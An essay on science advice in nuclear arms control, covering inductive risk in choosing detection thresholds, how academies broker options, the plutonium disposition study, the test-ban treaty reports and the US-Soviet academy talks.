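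Choosing a threshold means comparing the harm done by a false alarm, *F*, with the harm done by a missed test, *M*. The sensitive threshold does harm of 50*F* + *M* a year, and the strict one 5*F* + 4*M*. The sensitive threshold is therefore better if 45*F* is less than 3*M*, which means a missed test is more than fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. An analyst who thinks it is twenty times as bad should choose the sensitive threshold, and a colleague who thinks it is ten times as bad should choose the strict one, even if they agree on every fact about seismology.

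The break-even point also depends on how much cheating there is. If the country carries out only one test a year, the sensitive threshold misses 0.1 tests a year on average and the strict one 0.4, so the sensitive threshold is worth having only if a missed test is at least 150 times as bad as a false alarm. The number of tests depends on what a foreign government has secretly decided, which is much like Kennedy's problem with Khrushchev. Weapons are harder to advise on than reactors in this respect, because a government that learns the threshold can design its tests to stay below it, while a reactor does not adapt to the safety rules.

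The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) that how sure we need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that probability was high enough.

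Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, revived the argument with studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. If toxicologists demand very strong statistical evidence before they attribute a tumour to dioxin, they will report few false harms but miss some real ones, and public health will suffer. If they demand less, industry may pay for unnecessary regulation. A bigger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year experiment on 200 rats cost about $3 million, and with 50 rats at each dose it could not detect one extra cancer in every hundred animals.

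Douglas's main addition was that such judgements enter long before scientists state a conclusion. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, and regulators came to rely on it. Pathologists re-examined the slides of rat liver in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven experts in 1990 could not agree on how to classify some of the slides, so they voted. Their count led Maine to relax its rules. A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, and a regulator who sees only the final count will not know this happened.

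Douglas argues that values may affect only how much evidence scientists demand, given the consequences of a mistake, and not what they decide the evidence supports. In her account, a pathologist who sees tumours because she wants stricter rules is doing bad science. Douglas also approves of hiding from pathologists which animals received the chemical, where this works. It did not fully work here, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

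### Handing the choice to someone else

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists need not choose a threshold at all, because their proper task is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. On this view the seismologists should publish the whole table, add as many other thresholds as anyone wants, and let the foreign ministry decide. Isaac Levi objected differently. He distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and held that only the second requires value judgements. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and her allies have never refuted either objection.

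Douglas's answer is partly about how advice works in practice. People treat what scientists affirm as authoritative and act on it, so scientists share responsibility for mistakes they could have foreseen. Officials also cannot weigh risks they never hear about, such as the ones the pathologists took with their slides. In a later book she added that a probability is itself an estimate and may be wrong. Somebody has to decide whether it is accurate enough to report, and she regards that decision as a moral judgement too.

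The seismic network has the same problem. Suppose its designers based the figure of nine tests in ten on records of 40 past explosions, 36 of which were detected at the sensitive threshold. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 77% and 96%, so the country might be able to hide more than two tests in ten. Suppose also that the records for two of the four missed explosions came from a station that may have been faulty. If the designers discard those records, the detection rate rises to 36 out of 38, or 95%, and the expected number of missed tests falls by almost half. A minister who sees only the table can't tell that the designers made this choice.

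*In defence of the value free ideal* (Gregor Betz, 2013) is the most thorough defence of handing over the choice. Betz argues that in a democracy, collective goals should be set by institutions the voters have authorised, not by a handful of experts who slip their own preferences into the findings. He accepts that scientists would have to make arbitrary choices if officials needed a plain yes or no. But they can hedge instead, by reporting ranges, showing how the results change under different assumptions, or saying only that some outcome is possible. Betz thinks that if they hedge enough, their claims are as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic, and nobody worries about the inductive risk of believing that.

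For the network, following Betz's advice would mean reporting the range of detection rates, giving the result with and without the doubtful station, and adding that these figures hold only if future tests resemble past ones. A future test could differ if, for example, a country muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

Publishing the full trade-off solves most of the problem, because it leaves the larger decision to people who have to answer for it. In the example, the choice of threshold changes the number of missed tests from one to four and false alarms from fifty to five, whereas the two doubtful records change the expected misses by only about half a test. The scientists still make the smaller decisions about which complications are worth mentioning, since no report can list every choice its writers made. Douglas is right that some judgement always remains,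 but there may be too little of it to worry about.

But hedging also makes advice less informative. It is nearly always true that a test "may have taken place", so an official who hears only this learns very little. Betz acknowledges the worry that very careful advice might lead to worse decisions or that officials might ignore it. He replies that the critics who raise it offer no detailed evidence, but he agrees that it needs investigation.

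An academy has months to prepare a report, but a monitoring centre must decide within hours whether to alert the ministry, so it needs a threshold for raising the alarm. The government can still set that threshold in advance, provided that scientists have explained that there is a choice to make. Several academy reports on banning nuclear tests gave American officials a chance to consider such questions before they had to act on a suspicious signal.

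Philosophers still disagree about this. Douglas has since called value-free science "unacceptable science" in areas that inform public policy. Jacob Stegenga, by contrast, argues in *Bias in science can and must be exposed* that scientists should always try to keep values out of their research and can gradually shed their prejudices. An academy does not have to wait for philosophers to agree, because Betz and Douglas both want scientists to be open about uncertainty, and both object when an expert makes a contestable choice and presents the result as fact.

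### Brokers and advocates

Even if scientists can give mostly factual answers, they still have to decide how far to go beyond the question. *Scientists should engage in policy, but it's a balancing act* (Kathy Sykes, 2013) summarises four roles they can play, which Roger Pielke, an American scholar of science policy, described in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). For a test ban, a "pure scientist" would publish a paper on how rock carries seismic waves and leave officials to find it. A "science arbiter" would answer the ministry's question about the smallest explosion the network can detect. An "issue advocate" would campaign for or against the treaty. An "honest broker" would lay out the government's options, such as ratifying now, holding out for stricter inspections or staying out, and explain the likely results of each.

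Pielke recommends the broker's role where uncertainty or disagreement is high, and in weapons policy both usually are. The role offers something to each of the camps in Rome, because an academy acting as a broker can take up large and urgent questions without telling the government what to do. An arbiter has to leave such questions alone unless someone asks about a detail.

In 1994, more than a decade before Pielke's book, Gottstein proposed setting out options, including doing nothing. Wolfgang Frühwald, the president of the DFG, told Gottstein that he fully agreed. Gottstein also wanted scientists to study the psychological, legal, economic and political reasons why governments had not carried out the many existing solutions.

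Including inaction among the options is sensible because a ministry that cannot agree on a policy carries on as before, often without anyone having compared that course with the others. A table of options that omits inaction makes it appear to have no drawbacks. Gottstein's broader list of causes makes advising on options harder, because a committee of physicists can calculate what a seismic network would miss but has no special skill at predicting how a parliament will react to an accusation of cheating. Such advice therefore needs the mixture of disciplines that CISAC had and the Royal Society said it lacked.

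Advisers also have to choose which options to list. An adviser who leaves out unilateral disarmament, or a return to nuclear testing, has judged it not worth considering, and that judgement is partly political. A very long list avoids the problem but is not much use to a busy minister. As with thresholds, scientists can reduce their influence on the choice by explaining how they drew up the list, but they cannot eliminate that influence.

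The paediatrician Sir Peter Gluckman worked as a broker inside government, as chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister. In *The role of evidence and expertise in policy-making*, Gluckman (2018) says he prefers not to make recommendations and instead explains what each option would imply, so that politicians can weigh it against public opinion and their other considerations. He thinks the most important thing to tell a government is often "We do not know."

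Gluckman admires Douglas's work and agrees that judging whether the evidence is sufficient is the most important value judgement within science. But his remedy is closer to Betz's. He thinks the adviser should point out the gap between the evidence and the conclusion and let policymakers decide how to cross it. He also warns that people often argue about science when they really disagree about values, as he believes they have over climate change and genetically modified crops. Similarly, in arms control, a senator who distrusts a foreign government may find it easier to attack the seismometers, and then better seismometers will not change the senator's vote.

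In a chart of who is good at what, Gluckman gives academies top marks for bringing knowledge together but a low mark for brokering it, which he thinks government science advisers do best. He was one of those advisers, which may have influenced his ranking, but he also gives a reason. He could speak to ministers on any day and find out what they needed, whereas academies often write reports without first checking that the government wants an answer. On weapons, this access may also be a drawback, because an adviser in daily contact with ministers has less freedom to question a policy they are committed to.

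Marcia McNutt, as president of the US National Academy of Sciences, also argued that scientists should inform policy, not set it. She wrote in the journal *Science* that "science, at its most basic, is apolitical", because scientists get ahead by improving on other people's work or finding mistakes in it, not by agreeing with it. *Is science political?*, a post on the blog Science Surf, quotes her piece but casts doubt on this reason, and advises ambitious researchers to keep away from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers.

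Even if McNutt is right about careers, her argument covers only part of the problem. Mutual criticism is good at exposing errors of fact, but two teams of seismologists could correct each other's calculations for years and still prefer different thresholds without either being mistaken.

Other scientists allow themselves more room as individuals. Martin Rees, the British astronomer who helped to plan the early Amaldi Conferences, said in 2013 that scientists have a special responsibility to engage with policy, but that they speak as citizens, not experts, on its economic, social and ethical aspects. Sykes agrees but doubts that scientists always notice when they switch roles. She also thinks they were right to act as advocates when the Bush administration questioned whether humans were changing the climate. That seems a poor example of advocacy, because a scientist who insists that the climate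 is warming is answering a factual question. Sykes points out that demanding a particular remedy, such as geoengineering, is advocacy.

Academies were still divided on these questions in April 2017, when representatives of about a dozen of them met in Auckland at the invitation of the International Network for Government Science Advice (INGSA). INGSA's *The Role of National Academies in Science Advice to Governments* describes the discussion. A few participants felt strongly that academies should advocate policies, asking "if not us, then who?" Most thought that open advocacy would destroy any chance of influencing a government. They preferred to work with officials on framing the questions and to help the public understand the issues, in the hope that politicians would follow the voters. The majority view is close to what Gottstein came to believe about the public, but very different from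 the quiet academy he had described to Staab.

They also disagreed about recommendations. Some said that an academy has a duty to tell the public when the evidence clearly favours one policy. Others had found that recommending a policy was the fastest way to get governments to ignore them. They generally thought that an academy's report should discuss the available knowledge in full but make no specific recommendations.

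Nobody seems to have supplied figures on how often governments follow either kind of report, so the claim about being ignored rests on the participants' experience. Experiments on whether advocacy damages scientists' credibility with the public can test only part of this claim, because ministers have their own reasons for listening. Gluckman chaired INGSA and his office housed its secretariat, which may also matter because the majority's opinion was close to his own.

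The Auckland participants suggested that reports could "imply best options" without explicit recommendations, and that writers can often highlight the options that serve the public interest "without being seen to endorse any". This is hidden advocacy, which is worse than either open advocacy or honest brokering. If an academy says openly that it favours a treaty, a sceptical senator can allow for that when reading its figures. If it arranges the options so that the treaty looks best, the senator may miss it, or may discover it later and stop trusting the figures as well.

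### Panels that inform without prescribing

Some international bodies have written this division of labour into their rules. The largest is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its principles require its reports to be neutral on policy. Betz uses the IPCC as his main evidence that scientists can meet the value-free ideal.

Betz relies on a 2010 guidance note on how scientists writing the IPCC's fifth assessment should describe uncertainty. It distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the worst, scientists understand a process poorly or cannot measure it, and they should say so. If they know a little more, they can report whether a quantity will rise or fall, then its order of magnitude, then a range. With good enough evidence they can give the probability of an event, and at best a full probability distribution. On his reading,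 scientists who cannot agree at one level should drop to a less precise one. If they dispute the range, for instance, they should report only the order of magnitude.

The scheme would suit reports on weapons. An academy's committee might disagree about how many tests a network would miss but still agree that the network would miss more than one in ten. Readers would then know exactly what the committee was willing to endorse.

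Betz does not claim that the IPCC's reports always follow the note. A published reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that his defence fails because the IPCC must "translate" claims, and that he misjudges the force of the argument from inductive risk. The point about translation seems fair. Somebody has to turn a thousand pages of ranges and conditions into a few sentences that a minister will read, and decide which possibilities are serious enough to keep. An unlikely disaster is easy to drop at that stage, and whether to drop it depends on how bad it would be as well as how unlikely it is.

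The UN General Assembly has since created a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war and another on artificial intelligence, and it asked the AI panel for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, also does not recommend particular policies.

The nuclear panel has the most direct bearing on weapons. The effects of a nuclear war on the climate, harvests and people's health are a factual question, which the panel can study without saying whether any country should disarm. But the question is also trans-scientific in Weinberg's sense, because the answer depends heavily on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and nobody can test that by experiment. The panel may leave out a famine that would kill more people than the explosions if it reports only effects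 it considers well established, but critics will accuse it of scaremongering if it reports every effect it cannot exclude. It can probably do no better than give a range and state its assumptions, although newspapers are likely to print the largest number.

The European Commission has tried another solution, in which one group reviews the evidence and another writes the recommendations. SAPEA, a consortium of networks of European academies, reviews the evidence on a question. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, whose members are nominated by academies and other bodies, then uses the review to write recommendations for the Commission (SAPEA, *Interaction of academies on science advice*, 2024).

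This arrangement lets academies contribute to advice that reaches a definite conclusion without endorsing the conclusion themselves. Anyone who suspects the advisers of going beyond the evidence can compare the two documents. The drawback is that the advisers often write recommendations on topics they know little about, so they have to learn how to question the specialists. For the seismic network, the academies would supply the table of false alarms and missed tests, and the advisers would say which threshold they preferred and how bad they thought a missed test would be.

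## How narrow should the questions be?

Even an academy that keeps evidence and recommendations apart has to decide which questions to take up. The organisers of the Amaldi Conferences argued about this for much of the 1990s. Wolfgang Panofsky, CISAC's chairman, wanted well-defined questions and thorough answers. Others thought weapons alone had become too narrow a subject for security meetings, because the Cold War was over and civil wars had broken out in Europe.

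### Panofsky's test

One evening during the Cambridge conference in July 1991, the organisers discussed what the next meeting, in Heidelberg, should cover. According to Gottstein, they generally accepted Panofsky's test for any topic: "Can we make a real contribution?" They also wanted the academies to send experts, not "mere functionaries".

The test requires organisers to ask what these particular people could tell a government that it would not learn anyway. It rules out no subject. Physicists pass easily when they discuss how to dispose of plutonium, but probably fail on nationalism, where a historian might pass.

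In practice Panofsky nearly always argued for narrower topics. When some of the organisers met in Beijing that September and chose very broad themes, he wrote to Gottstein that more restricted topics would be easier for authors and session organisers to handle. The Heidelberg programme still covered subjects ranging from the role of the United Nations to biological weapons. In December 1992 Gottstein suggested using the same kind of meeting for other global problems, and Panofsky replied that academies should strengthen their advice on arms control and produce "well-prepared papers on narrow subjects".

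Yet in January 1990, soon after the revolutions in eastern Europe, Panofsky had warned that a focus on nuclear disarmament alone "may be too narrow". The two opinions, which Gottstein contrasts, are compatible because an academy can change its list of subjects in response to events and still keep each paper narrow.

### The case for breadth

At Heidelberg in July 1992, the weapons specialists wanted to keep to their subject. But Claude Fréjacques, vice president of the French academy, and several participants from eastern Europe wanted academies to work on environmental disasters, climate change, migration, nationalism and civil war too, with help from lawyers, historians and psychologists. The presidents of the academies of Croatia, Lithuania and Kazakhstan, all newly independent countries, were there, and the war in Bosnia had begun that spring. Many of these participants probably saw ethnic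 war as a more immediate danger than nuclear war.

Gottstein, who sided with them, also argued that global problems affect one another, and that the best solution to one can get in the way of solving another. A committee that looks at a single problem may not notice such conflicts.

The conferences' Guidelines allowed only a limited "window" for these subjects, but participants soon gave them more time. Ethnic and religious strife was one of the main topics in 1994 at Jablonna, near Warsaw, and participants spent considerable time on migration in 1995 at Piacenza. After that, these subjects got less time again. A full session near Siena in 2002 covered racism and migration, but Gottstein concedes that the conferences never treated any other global threat as thoroughly as nuclear weapons.

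He partly blames himself. Several colleagues had offered to help him extend the conferences to other problems, but it would have been a full-time job and he did not have the strength for it. Giorgio Salvini had said in 1994 that academies should do their homework before a conference, citing a plutonium study that Panofsky had coordinated. Nobody did comparable homework on migration. The experience of the 1990s is therefore weak evidence about whether academies can contribute on broader subjects. It does suggest that each new subject needs about as much preparation as the old one, and that adding a session to a conference cannot replace that preparation.

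### Fifty tons of plutonium

The study that Salvini admired, CISAC's *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (National Academy of Sciences, 1994), grew out of talks in March 1992 between CISAC and its counterpart at the Russian Academy of Sciences. After a briefing on the talks, General Brent Scowcroft, President George H.W. Bush's national security adviser, asked for a full study of what to do with plutonium from dismantled warheads. Every CISAC member endorsed the study except one, who had been unable to take part.

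Arms cuts were about to leave the United States and Russia with at least 50 metric tons of surplus plutonium each. A bomb needs several kilograms, so 50 tons would be enough for 10,000 bombs at five kilograms each. The committee called the surplus "a clear and present danger". Thieves might steal it, or either government might put it back into weapons.

The committee had to decide how safe to make weapons plutonium. The world's civilian reactors had already produced several times as much plutonium as the military programmes, and they added 60 to 70 tons a year. Most of it was in spent fuel, which is so radioactive for the first few decades that the plutonium is hard to extract. The committee wanted weapons plutonium to become equally hard to recover. Going much further would achieve little by itself, because anyone seeking plutonium could turn to the larger civilian stock.

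It found two promising ways to do this. One was to mix the plutonium into fuel for existing reactors, and the other was to melt it into glass together with highly radioactive waste. Burial in deep boreholes might be as good, but researchers knew less about it. None of these methods would reduce the surplus substantially for at least a decade. Even the comparison with spent fuel proved hard to apply, and a later panel returned to it in the National Academies' *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard*.

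For Panofsky, a committee could work on a narrow subject and still advise on policy. The committee urged both countries to declare all their warheads and bomb materials, stop making more material for weapons, and let each other monitor the reductions. It also wanted better security for such materials everywhere. But it declined to judge the future of civilian nuclear power.

Governments followed part of the advice. The two countries agreed in 2000 to dispose of 34 tons each, but Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, and in 2018 the United States abandoned the unfinished plant meant to turn its share into reactor fuel. The committee had expected the total cost of its recommendations to be several billion dollars at most, but the estimates for this plant alone had grown well beyond that. It had also argued that cost should matter less than security. The committee's physics has held up better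 than its cost estimate, which supports Gottstein's view that advisers should study what prevents governments from carrying out a good solution.

### The test-ban reports

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, however small. President Clinton signed it in 1996, but in 1999 the Senate refused to approve it. In April 2000 Clinton's special adviser on the treaty, General John Shalikashvili, asked the academy about three technical concerns raised in the Senate debate. Could the United States keep its warheads safe and reliable without tests? Could monitors detect cheating? What could other countries gain from tests too small to detect?

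The answers appeared in the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). The physicist John Holdren chaired a committee of eleven that included former directors of weapons laboratories, a weapons specialist from Livermore, a seismologist, a retired admiral, and Panofsky. The National Research Council, the academies' operating arm, updated the report in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) at the request of the White House science office and the vice president's office.

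The hardest technical problem was decoupling, which means muffling a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. People often said this could make the signal 70 times weaker, so that a test of one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) would look like one of about 14 tons. But Holdren and colleagues found that only one test, of about 0.4 kilotons, had ever achieved this. A larger explosion needs a larger cavity and is more likely to leak radioactive gas. A country might also hide a test behind a big mining blast, but the usual kind of blast would mask a nuclear explosion only about a tenth as powerful.

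| | 2002 report | 2012 report |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions that monitors would detect if nobody hid them | 1 kiloton or more in any environment, and often less | Well below 1 kiloton underground |
| Explosions that a country might hide | Nothing above 1 or 2 kilotons with confidence | Below a few kilotons worldwide, and at most a few hundred tons in well-monitored places |
| US warheads without tests | Reliable, given enough money and staff | Reliable on the same condition, with better methods than expected in 2002 |
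| What hidden tests could achieve | Little for Russia or China, and less for beginners | Some modernisation, but probably no new types of strategic weapon |

The 2012 figures for hidden explosions cover only what the international network and other open sources can detect, and American intelligence can detect more. The figures also depend on how much risk of detection a country testing in secret will accept. Across most of the northern continents, a country that wanted no more than a 10% chance of detection would have to stay below one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, even with perfect decoupling.

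Both committees also reported findings that opponents of the treaty could use. Holdren and colleagues did not think the United States could certify new warhead designs to its usual standard without tests. The National Research Council warned that the country was not collecting enough data on its ageing warheads, and that an inexperienced state could build a simple bomb without testing it.

### What the committees said about ratification

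Neither committee told the Senate how to vote. The National Academy of Sciences explained in 2002 that the decision depended on weighing all the treaty's benefits against all its drawbacks, which "entails political judgments as well as technical ones", and nobody had asked the committee to do that. The 2012 committee worded many of its recommendations to apply whether or not the treaty came into force, including one that the United States support the international monitoring network. The report took no position, according to a release carried by the Carnegie Endowment.

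The earlier committee came close to taking a position on the test ban treaty. It compared the worst outcome without a treaty, sophisticated nuclear weapons in the hands of many more adversaries, with the worst that hidden testing could do under one. It concluded that the first posed "far bigger threats to US security". This compares only dangers and omits some of the treaty's other drawbacks, such as giving up new warhead designs. But it also relies on a political forecast that open testing might wreck the Non-Proliferation Treaty and lead countries like Japan and South Korea to build bombs. Seismology cannot support that forecast, and a senator who doubted it would have good reason to think the committee had gone beyond its technical questions.

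Readers drew still broader conclusions. The headline of Physics Today's *NAS Finds No Flaws in Nuclear Treaty* (2002) was a verdict on the whole treaty, although the committee had only called the main technical concerns manageable. Ten years later, Brookings' *New Support for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* described the neutral update as strengthening the case for ratification. Critics who spoke at the event on which the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* was based thought the update had come at "an all-too-convenient time" for President Obama.

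Opponents also used the findings. A 2016 article in *The National Interest*, collected in the National Academies' *Media Coverage*, said that according to the academy a country could conceal tests of up to 1,000 to 2,000 tons. The committee had instead said that nobody could confidently hide anything larger, which does not mean that a country could count on hiding a test of 1,500 tons. Campaigners have less to distort in a narrow finding than in a recommendation, but they can still change its emphasis.

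### What governments did, and where the treaty stands

The 2002 report came too late for the decision it was meant to inform. The committee approved its draft in December 2000, but peer review and repeated checks for classified information lasted until June 2002. The committee did give Shalikashvili a progress report before he finished his own advice in January 2001. By the time the full report was public, George W. Bush was president, and the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* noted that his administration would not ask the Senate to reconsider the treaty. Obama supported the treaty but never brought it to a vote.

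The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. It had still not taken effect thirty years after Clinton signed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. China and the United States have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The United States has instead relied on a moratorium that began in October 1992. It was supposed to last nine months, but President Clinton extended it and President George W. Bush kept it (Congressional Research Service 2008). In late 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order went to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. Experts agreed that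 if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up (Losey 2025, *Experts*).

Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. At the end of August 2026, the UN disarmament chief was still pleading against a resumption of nuclear testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The United States has set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. According to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, the aim is to get better at detecting the kind of test that China allegedly conducts. The 2012 committee had recommended research on this problem, so the government has found a use for the narrow technical advice even though the treaty remains stalled.

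### One treaty, three questions

People who argue about the test ban often switch between questions of very different width.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Who is needed |
|---|---|---|
| How small an explosion can a country hide? | Sensors, geology and records of past explosions | Seismologists, nuclear physicists and specialists in radioactive gases |
| Can the treaty be verified? | Also what a cheat could gain, and whether inspectors could get in | Also weapon designers, intelligence analysts, lawyers and diplomats |
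| Should a state ratify it? | Also the state's military needs, its allies, and what other countries would do | Also military planners, regional experts and elected politicians |

An academy can answer the question about hidden explosions almost entirely with the expertise of its own members and their colleagues, and more work improves the answer. The arms control specialist Pierce Corden counted sensors at 280 of the international network's 321 planned sites in 2013.

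Verification, which sounds just as technical, depends on more than the size of the smallest detectable explosion. A missed test of 200 tons matters a great deal if it helps a country to build a new missile warhead, and much less if it only confirms what the country's designers already know. The committees therefore needed people who had designed bombs. Verification also depends on the treaty's rules. The 2012 committee judged that inspectors would probably find evidence of an explosion above 0.1 kilotons if they knew where to look and nobody obstructed them, but an inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

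Deciding whether to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty involves more than technical questions. A commission on America's nuclear posture split over ratification in 2009. The Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CTBT Back in the Spotlight* reports that its vice chair, the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, worried about weak inspections and about "hydronuclear" tests, which release less nuclear energy than the chemical explosive that sets them off. Schlesinger had reviewed the academy's 2002 report, so he knew the technical case well. The 2012 committee agreed that such tests might help Russia somewhat, but doubted that they would produce new strategic weapons. Even a perfect estimate of the tests' value would not settle how much risk to accept.

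The commissioners did agree that the government should make a comprehensive assessment of the treaty's benefits, costs and risks. The academy had not been asked for one in 2002. By Panofsky's test its restraint was sensible, since a committee of physicists has little to add on how Japan would react to Chinese tests. But someone has to weigh the technical findings alongside the political ones, and a narrow report is much less useful to a government that never does. An academy could set out the options with a committee that has a wider range of expertise, and still leave the choice to the Senate.

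### Accurate answers that mislead

A narrow task can also produce a correct but misleading answer. In 1975 the National Academy of Sciences published a study of the long-term, worldwide effects of a large nuclear war. The US arms control agency had asked mainly about places far from the targets, so the committee left out both the people the explosions would kill directly and the collapse of economies and governments. It expected severe damage to the ozone layer but thought humanity as a whole would probably survive.

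The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for arms control, objected that this made nuclear war look survivable. The academy could fairly answer that it had kept to its task and never called such a war tolerable. But newspapers usually leave out a committee's terms of reference, so a reader who learns that the human species would survive may easily miss that the committee was not counting the dead in Moscow and New York. A committee that leaves out the largest part of the harm should say so in the same sentence as its main conclusion.

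The committee also unintentionally left out the smoke from burning cities. It considered dust, but researchers did not identify smoke as a serious danger to the climate until 1982. The academy returned to the subject in a 1985 report and found a clear possibility of severe cooling over much of the northern hemisphere, though with very large uncertainties. This time the task covered the atmosphere and left out what the cold would do to harvests and people, including how many might starve.

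The National Academies' 2025 study was broader. Congress requested it, and its committee traced the effects of a nuclear war from explosions and fires through smoke and climate to ecosystems, food and society. The study concentrated on the weeks to decades after a war, so it too left out the immediate deaths. It gave no single estimate of the total harm because researchers know too little about several of the steps, but it identified where better data and models would help. Asking a broader question removed some of the misleading gaps but made the answer less definite. The study is therefore more useful to a government deciding what research to fund than to a citizen who wants to know how bad a nuclear war would be.

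### Missile defence

The American Physical Society's study of missile defence suggests that narrow technical work does not necessarily keep scientists out of politics. The society is a professional body for physicists, not an academy, but its study was the kind that the advocates of limited questions in Rome had wanted. The panel examined whether American defences could stop long-range missiles, particularly in a small attack by North Korea, and concluded in 2022 that they could not do so reliably.

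The society withdrew the study that year because of an error and did not reissue it until 2025. The main conclusion was the same, but weeks earlier President Trump had ordered a much more ambitious shield for the whole country. Assumptions about the speed of an interceptor or the number of decoys now strengthened or weakened the case for one of the president's favourite programmes, and the physicists could not avoid that by writing more cautiously.

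The error gave supporters of missile defence a reason to distrust the panel and kept the study out of circulation for about three years. But the society was able to find the mistake, correct it and check whether the conclusion still held. If the panel had only declared a missile shield unwise, critics would have had no calculation to check.

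## What have private talks between academies achieved?

Outsiders can check much less about private talks between academies than about a published study. CISAC has held such talks since 1981, first with the Soviet academy and later with Chinese and Indian scientists, and some participants say these led to restraints on weapons. Most of the evidence comes from those participants, but a few confidential papers from each side have since become public.

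### Permission from Moscow

The US academy set up CISAC in May 1980 with sixteen members under Marvin Goldberger, a physicist and president of the California Institute of Technology. The Americans twice proposed regular exchanges on security and disarmament to the Soviet academy that summer. The Soviet academy could not accept without permission, so in December it wrote to the Central Committee of the Communist Party, explaining that CISAC's members wanted to send recommendations to their own governments "without giving them excessive publicity".

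The Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) contains a translation of the top-secret reply. On 16 December, five party secretaries approved preliminary talks in Moscow for the following month. They also told the academy to agree the delegation's membership and instructions with the foreign ministry and the party's science department, then submit both to the Central Committee for confirmation.

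The Soviet delegates were therefore less independent than the word "unofficial" implies. This was part of their value to the Americans, who could expect anything interesting they told the delegates to reach Soviet policymakers. Dissidents would have spoken more freely but would not have been reporting to anyone in government.

### Inside the meetings

The two committees first met in Moscow in June 1981 to settle their procedures and a broad agenda. After that they usually met once or twice a year, for two or three days at a time, alternating between the two capitals. They had met eight times by April 1986 and twelve times by 1988.

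The first Soviet chairman was Nikolai Inozemtsev, who directed an institute for international relations. He recruited Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the academy, who later succeeded him. Velikhov told Metta Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, that the other Soviet members included the space scientist Roald Sagdeev, the military analyst Andrei Kokoshin and a general whose name he had forgotten. The Americans included the IBM physicist Richard Garwin, the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty and the former arms negotiator Spurgeon Keeny.

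According to Gottstein, Panofsky summed up CISAC's ground rule as "No agreements, no joint declarations, no publicity". The rule applied only to the talks, since CISAC's terms of reference allowed public recommendations. The existence of the talks was also public. The Harvard Crimson's *Soviets Pessimistic on Nuclear Arms Control* (1982) reported on a Moscow meeting a few weeks after twelve Americans attended it. CISAC kept American officials fully informed of its plans and of what happened at the meetings.

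According to minutes from April 1986, which the National Academy of Sciences (1986) marked "privileged", the delegations led by Panofsky and Sagdeev discussed biological weapons, verification, missile defence, the balance of forces in Europe and halving nuclear arsenals.

Panofsky asked whether the Soviet side wanted to ban both nuclear and conventional cruise missiles or find a way to tell them apart. Kokoshin did not know how the official negotiators in Geneva were handling the problem. He personally thought both kinds should be banned, even though each side would lose some promising conventional weapons.

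On chemical weapons, a Soviet delegate called Ustinov thought that only small details remained to be settled. Doty replied that it might never be possible to verify that a country had no hidden stocks. He said the Americans saw much more left to do than the Soviets did. Keeny was surprised by Ustinov's optimism.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested that a chemical weapons treaty that left some room for violations might increase confidence, since neither side would be helpless if the other cheated. This is a serious idea, but an official negotiator who said it to an adversary would risk being accused at home of permitting cheating. Ustinov largely defended a proposal that Gorbachev had already made in January. The minutes suggest that privacy made some participants more candid, though others kept to the official position.

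### A moratorium in space

The minutes do not record whether anyone changed a policy afterwards. Participants make their strongest case for the March 1983 meeting in Washington, where Velikhov and Garwin discussed a ban on weapons in space. Velikhov also told the Americans to expect a plan for a space-based missile shield. They assured him it would never happen, but Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative about a week later.

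Back in Moscow, Velikhov spoke to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, one of the most senior Soviet officers. In August the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, declared that his country would stop testing anti-satellite weapons. In his 1989 article *Arms Control Physics*, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel wrote that the meeting had helped persuade the Soviet government. He added that the draft treaty that government presented to the United Nations that month drew a good deal on a model by Garwin and another American physicist, Kurt Gottfried.

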